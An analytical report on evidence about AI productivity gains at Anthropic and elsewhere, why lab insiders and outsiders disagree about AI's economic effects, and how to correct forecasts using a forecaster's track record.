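Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure. It objects that Anthropic gave almost no details of the survey and did not explain what "productivity" meant. Read literally, the figure implies that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work at four times normal speed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The author thinks this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55. The author also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

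Even if staff did work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by much less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research estimates the speed of research as

(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research also assumes that research produces two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the rest. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

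The result depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood Research considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on staff speed is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With these values, a fourfold increase in staff speed would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

The same employee can also give several honest answers to "how much faster are you?" Joan is a hypothetical researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as reading, planning and meetings. AI now makes her coding four times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. She still codes for 20 hours a week, because coding is now so quick that there is always another chart or tool worth making.

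| Question to Joan | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster do you write code? | Given | 4 times |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (80 + 20) ÷ 40 hours | 2.5 times |
| How much faster could you finish the work you used to do in a week? | 40 ÷ (5 + 20) hours | 1.6 times |

Joan's work is now between 1.6 and 2.5 times as valuable as before. She could have done 1.6 times as much of her old mix of work, and presumably chose the new mix because she thought it was worth more, so 1.6 is the lower bound. The gain falls short of 2.5 because the extra code is worth less per hour than the code she already thought worth writing by hand. If all her colleagues were like her, overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Redwood Research's formula.

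The example also shows that Redwood Research and Anthropic's staff could both be right. In the August 2026 survey, most staff said that a *suitable* task takes a quarter of the time or less. Joan would agree, although AI has sped up her whole job by much less than a factor of four. The growth model applies the saving only to work that AI can do and that people use it for, so Redwood Research's doubts about the fourfold figure don't by themselves show that the staff overestimated the saving in August.

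METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. Respondents were asked about value in three different ways, and their median answers were that AI multiplied it by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

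Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to fill in a long survey about AI.

Another approach is to estimate research output from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge. METR published such an estimate by its researcher Thomas Kwa, though some of his colleagues disagree with it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, a standard economic model implies that they now produce about 2.8 (√8) times as much. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because some of the new code matters less. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the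 same job, as it may have done in the 2025 trial, the figure falls to about 2.

Anthropic describes the eightfold increase in code as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The outside estimates for Anthropic's staff, from 1.55 to about 2.5 times, are well below the staff's own fourfold figure but still represent a large gain.

### What Anthropic's records add

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined the company's employment records, which don't depend on staff remembering how they used to work, with logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. It found that by August 2026, agents that employees had started were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

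Like OpenAI's count of agent workdays, this ratio measures how much the agents are used, not how many people they could replace. According to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR, the researchers added up the hours of every agent, including agents started by other agents, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. Ten agents that each spend an hour looking for the same bug therefore add ten hours to the total. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1.

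Output per person also rose. By mid-2026 engineers were making about five times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025. Salespeople closed more deals each, and the legal team processed more contracts. But Anthropic tripled in size in a year while its revenue soared, and strong customer demand lets each salesperson close more deals with or without AI.

Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They measured how each adopter's output changed after adoption and subtracted the change among non-adopters over the same months. This removes fixed differences between people, such as talent, and changes that affected everyone, such as a busy quarter. The adopters' code output rose considerably after they began using agents.

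The comparison still can't prove that agents caused the whole increase, because engineers chose when to start using them. An engineer who moves from planning a product to building it would write more code that month even without an agent, but also has a good reason to try one. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by giving teams access to a new model on randomly chosen dates.

Worse code doesn't seem to explain the increase. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that the same person had added to the same part of the codebase in the same month, and found that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by hand. This suggests that agents' code doesn't have more obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence of the code's value, since engineers may not bother to delete a working tool that hardly anyone uses.

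The records are good evidence that Anthropic's staff produce much more code and use agents far more than they did a year ago. They are weaker evidence of how much more useful work gets done, and they cover only one company, which sells the tool in question. Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. If people responded no faster, even a model that worked instantly would shorten these sessions by only 20%.

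People can't read everything the agents write, either. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take to read a week's output at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists their results: 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers must skim, test the code without reading it, or ask another agent to check it.

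This changes the work staff do. In a sample of summaries of employees' chats with Claude, the share about managing agents, such as planning their work or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Some press coverage reported this as 22% of employees' time, which Wilmers and colleagues did not measure. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

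Staff may misjudge how much time AI saves them. An engineer may remember that an agent wrote a program in ten minutes but forget the half hour spent explaining the task, answering the agent's questions and checking the result.

### Fewer junior engineers

Anthropic has also acted on its view of what AI can do. Between March 2025 and June 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The junior share hardly changed in other departments, so the cause was probably specific to technical work. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

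Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff, but if the technical staff tripled along with the rest of the company, Anthropic employed about twice as many of them as before. The smaller share therefore doesn't establish that AI agents cut Anthropic's entry-level hiring, as the headline on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says. Anthropic may also have hired more senior people because a famous, fast-growing company can attract them. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study because the company was about to go public.

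Hiring decisions are better evidence of what managers believe than survey answers are, because a manager who wrongly thinks AI can do a junior engineer's work will soon be short of help. But people can act on a sincere belief and still be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers mostly chose to use AI when they were allowed to, and it slowed them down.

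## Why insiders and outsiders disagree, and how far to discount either

Insiders may expect faster change than outsiders because they know more, because programming has given them a misleading picture of other work, because labs attract people who already expected it, or because they have a financial stake in bold forecasts. Outsiders may also underestimate the change. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they call for different corrections. Better information is a reason to move towards the insiders' view, while a financial stake is a reason to discount it.

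### What insiders see early

Axios reported in September 2026 that staff at frontier labs use new models weeks before the public does and see early results from future models months ahead. IT之家 adds that Anthropic's staff have bigger budgets for AI tools than most workers. If this greater access explains why insiders and outsiders disagree, insiders should have the largest advantage on questions about the near future, and outsiders should move toward the insiders' views once they can use the same models.

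Anthropic's August surveys fit this only partly. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public disagreed mainly about the years up to 2030, and staff can learn little about those years from a model a few weeks from release.

Seeing a model a few weeks early also gives staff only a short lead. Anthropic's Peter McCrory told the Harvard forum in September that the range of tasks models can do on their own doubles every four to seven months, according to Zhao. At that pace, a model that staff get eight weeks early would handle only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the range of tasks that the best public model can.

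Inside knowledge has not always produced good forecasts either, even about the insiders' own company. Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's code was wrong, as was Anthropic's forecast of its revenue.

Insiders also see what happens to a company when nearly everyone in it uses AI. In October 2026 McCrory told Business Insider that Anthropic was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's Chinese account. He argued that changes inside the company may therefore show what will happen elsewhere.

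Other figures suggest that the size of this lead depends on how it is measured. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work. If the US economy were a year and a half behind them, American workers would reach that level with AI by mid-2027 at the latest. Yet only 16% of US employees used AI every day in the third quarter of 2026. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. Anthropic's technical staff recalled having already passed 18% in 2024, so if the experts are right, the lead is about six years.

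The lag may be much shorter among software firms. Claude wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, and the companies that DX tracks may have been approaching that share by spring 2026. McCrory's estimate falls between the two lags and could be about right for office-based firms that have adopted AI eagerly.

AI developers' head start in using AI helps them forecast its effects elsewhere only if other firms follow the same path. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, which resembles Anthropic's own shift away from junior technical hires. They also said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which is probably harder for an old insurance company than for Anthropic, founded in 2021. Because the interviews covered only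 Anthropic's customers, they are a poor guide to firms that tried AI and gave up.

### Software as a guide to other work

Programming suits AI unusually well. The work is digital, and a programmer can often run the code and see within seconds whether it works, whereas a lawyer who drafts a bad clause may learn of it years later, in court. Insiders who have watched AI transform programming may expect other jobs to change just as fast.

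If this explanation is right, insiders should forecast software well and expect change too soon in other fields. Their record roughly fits this pattern. Altman's prediction about agents came true on time for programming but remains unproven in other occupations. AI's success in mathematics also fits, since a computer can check a proof.

People outside the labs who do similar work should also share some of the insiders' expectations, and they do. IT之家 reports that in the August survey, workers in repair, production and transport expected AI to be able to do the smallest share of their jobs by 2030, while people in technology, business and finance expected a larger share. In another survey, Anthropic found that the share of workers who saw a threat to their job rose by 1.3 points for every 10-point increase in a measure of how much people already used Claude for the tasks in their occupation.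 This relationship is weak, since even a 50-point difference between two occupations would go with only a 6.5-point difference in the share who saw a threat.

Claude's success also seems to depend on having someone there to correct it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when other software sent Claude tasks, its success rate fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, where a person can point out mistakes and ask again, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% only at about 19 hours. People may bring different tasks to chats, so correction may not explain the whole difference. In programming, automatic tests can do some of the correcting, but in most office work a person has to do it.

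How much people use AI in other fields can't show whether insiders or sceptics are right. Fortune (2026) describes a study by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, which found that AI could in theory do most tasks in law, finance, management and office administration, but that in most fields people used Claude for only a fraction of what was feasible. That gap could mean that much change is still to come, as an insider might argue, or that the tool is less useful than it looks, as a sceptic might.

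### Who joins a lab

Someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to apply for a job at a frontier lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, whose members worry about what very powerful AI could do. Many of them presumably expected rapid progress before they saw anything confidential. Kokotajlo certainly did, since he published *What 2026 Looks Like* a year before OpenAI hired him.

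If selection explains most of the gap, new staff should already hold bold views on their first day. No frontier lab appears to have published a comparison of new and long-serving staff. Anthropic could attempt one, since its 2025 staff questionnaire asked when each person had joined. The result would be hard to interpret, because people who chose a small, safety-minded start-up in 2021 may differ from those who chose a famous company about to sell shares in 2026. If long-serving staff were bolder, the cause could be what they had seen since joining or the kind of person who joined early.

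Selection may also have affected who answered the August poll. Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by late November; 1,334 had replied in August. Unless the company nearly doubled in three months, most of its staff didn't reply. If it had 4,000 employees in August, and only half of those who didn't reply expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure for the whole company would be about 64%, not 91%. That would still be well above the public's 39%.

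Staff can also pick up beliefs after joining without learning anything new about the technology. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". A new employee who grows more confident after a year of these talks may have learned something from them, or may just have adopted their colleagues' views.

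The staff could still be right. People who expected rapid progress in 2021 and joined a lab have been closer to the truth about AI's abilities than most people who stayed away. But if a thousand people joined because they already shared a view, their agreement shouldn't count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence for it.

### Shares and sales pitches

Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Fortune reported that the listing would make the average employee worth over $40 million. If most of that is in Anthropic shares, a 1% rise in the price would add about $400,000 to that employee's wealth. A few very rich early hires pull the average up, but even a much smaller holding gives employees a reason to hope, and perhaps to believe, that AI will transform the economy.

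Leaders also have an audience to persuade. Hamel and Zanini argue in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) that bold claims about AGI and mass job losses have provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

Anthropic's staff were no more modest in an internal poll than the company is in public. If leaders were exaggerating for investors and regulators, the staff's forecasts should have been more modest. Amodei had warned that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20%, and IT之家 reports that most of the staff expect it to exceed 12% in 2030. Most US workers expect about 8% or less. The median Anthropic employee also expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

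The staff expect even more growth than in Anthropic's published "extreme" scenario, which led to headlines such as Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts US GDP in that scenario at $44.44 trillion in January 2030, compared with $33.56 trillion without AI.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are not telling the public a much bolder story than their staff believe. It is weaker evidence that money has no influence on their views. The staff own shares too, and a financial interest can influence what people sincerely believe. Anthropic also chose to publish the results.

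People who have left a lab provide another test. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, even though this put his shares at risk, and then co-wrote *AI 2027*. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day the shares began trading, he spoke at a protest demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, according to Nolan. Neither man seems to have concluded after leaving that AI was overrated.

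Former employees who make the news are unrepresentative. An engineer who leaves because the technology is disappointing probably takes another job without making the news. Many people who leave also keep the shares they have earned, so they still have a financial interest. Testing this properly would require surveying all former staff and asking what they still own, which nobody appears to have done.

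Some of what the labs publish does not help their sales. Anthropic's economists halved their estimate of AI's productivity gains after they counted Claude's failures, The Decoder reports. In October 2026, days before Anthropic filed to go public, Amodei urged slower development of the most advanced AI to allow for safety reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026). Axios notes that critics see such warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". The critics may be right in some cases, but if boasts and warnings both count as marketing, no statement from a lab could be evidence against their view.

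### What outsiders get wrong

The gap could also come from outsiders' mistakes. Economists who expect little change often reason from the slow spread of earlier technologies. Others rely on old evidence, such as METR's first trial, or have little experience using AI. Axios writes that many Americans, when told that today's AI will transform their lives, look at their own experience and "wonder what the fuss is about".

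Lack of AI use probably explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. If it were the main cause, heavy users should expect much faster progress than light users, but the survey of Claude users found no such pattern. Use may matter more for beliefs about time saved, where Anthropic's staff and other workers disagree even about how much time AI saves now.

By reasoning from past technologies, outsiders have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities. The same reasoning has so far worked much better for predicting AI's effects on jobs and growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that adoption is often slower than many in the technology industry predict.

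In Zhao's account of the Harvard forum, Furman argued that the parts of the economy AI can't automate may limit overall growth, however good AI becomes at the rest. But if McCrory is right that firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI, forecasters who predict slow change and those who predict fast change should both expect today's low unemployment and ordinary growth, so these conditions don't yet favour either group by much.

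### A survey that could separate the causes

Existing data can distinguish between some of these explanations. The staff poll is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's leaders make more dramatic predictions in public than their colleagues believe. Comparisons between occupations show that the kind of work matters but leaves much of the gap unexplained.

Selection, inside information, company culture and share ownership are much harder to separate, because all four apply to a typical Anthropic employee. Researchers would need to compare groups that differ on these factors.

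| Group | Chose to join a lab | Sees unreleased models | Owns the lab's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires, before they start | Yes | No | Not yet |
| The same people a year later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who turned down a job offer | No | No | No |
| Outside testers with early access | No | Yes | No |
| Former staff who kept their shares | Yes | No | Yes |

The most useful comparison would follow new hires. Suppose 80% of them expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 before they start, and 90% do a year later. The 41-point gap between their initial 80% and the public's 39% could not come from anything they saw at the lab. Some of the later 10-point rise might reflect widely read news, because the public's figure rose by five points between August and September 2026 alone. If the figure for people who turned down an offer rose from 70% to 75% over the same year, about five points of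 the new hires' rise could be attributed to joining.

Even then, the remaining five points could come from unreleased models, from Amodei's talks or from the shares. To help tell these apart, the survey could ask new hires for probabilities on questions that resolve within a few months, then score their answers. Information from unreleased models should make their forecasts more accurate. Talks and shares might make the forecasts bolder, but there is no reason to expect them to improve Brier scores. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep the answers confidential, because people who have just accepted a job may tell their new employer what they think it wants to hear.

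### Correcting a forecaster by their record

A reader can correct for a forecaster's errors without knowing what causes them. Suppose that only 60% of the things a forecaster called 90% likely have happened. If her record is long and the new question is like the old ones, the reader should treat her next 90% forecast as about 60%.

If her record is short, she may just have been unlucky. One simple method is to credit her at the start with 20 imaginary forecasts that match her stated confidence, so that 18 came true, and then add her real record:

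corrected probability = (18 + number that came true) ÷ (20 + number of forecasts)

The choice of 20 is a judgement about how far to trust a stranger. A more suspicious reader would choose a smaller number, which would give the real record more weight.

| Nadia's record at 90% | True success rates it is compatible with (95% interval) | What her next 90% should count for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 came true | 15–95% | 84% |
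| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 80% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 65% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57–63% | 61% |

All four records have the same 60% success rate, but the first is hardly evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about one time in twelve.

A hundred forecasts can amount to a short track record if their outcomes depend on the same thing, such as how fast language models improve. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, a hundred forecasts carry about as much information as five independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). Nadia's next 90% forecast would then count as about 84%, instead of the 65% the table gives for a hundred forecasts.

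A hand-picked record can mislead more than a short one. Suppose Nadia is perfectly calibrated, and 90 of her 100 forecasts came true. A critic quotes all 10 failures and 15 of the successes. Readers see 15 successes out of 25, or 60%, and wrongly discount her forecasts. A longer list of quotations chosen the same way wouldn't help.

The lab leaders' record has all of these problems, and in most of their predictions they used "may" or "could" instead of giving a probability. Amodei did give a probability of 70% or 80% for the arrival of Nobel-level models. But there is no complete list of his earlier forecasts at that level of confidence, so nobody can calculate how much weight to give the figure. His record of forecasting AI's abilities would also be the wrong basis for correcting his forecasts about jobs.

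The same method applies to outsiders. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave four AI results an average probability of about 10%, and all four happened. Adding these to 20 imaginary forecasts at 10%, two of which came true, gives (2 + 4) ÷ (20 + 4), so their next 10% forecast on a similar question should be read as 25%. If the four related results count as a single outcome, the corrected figure is 14%.
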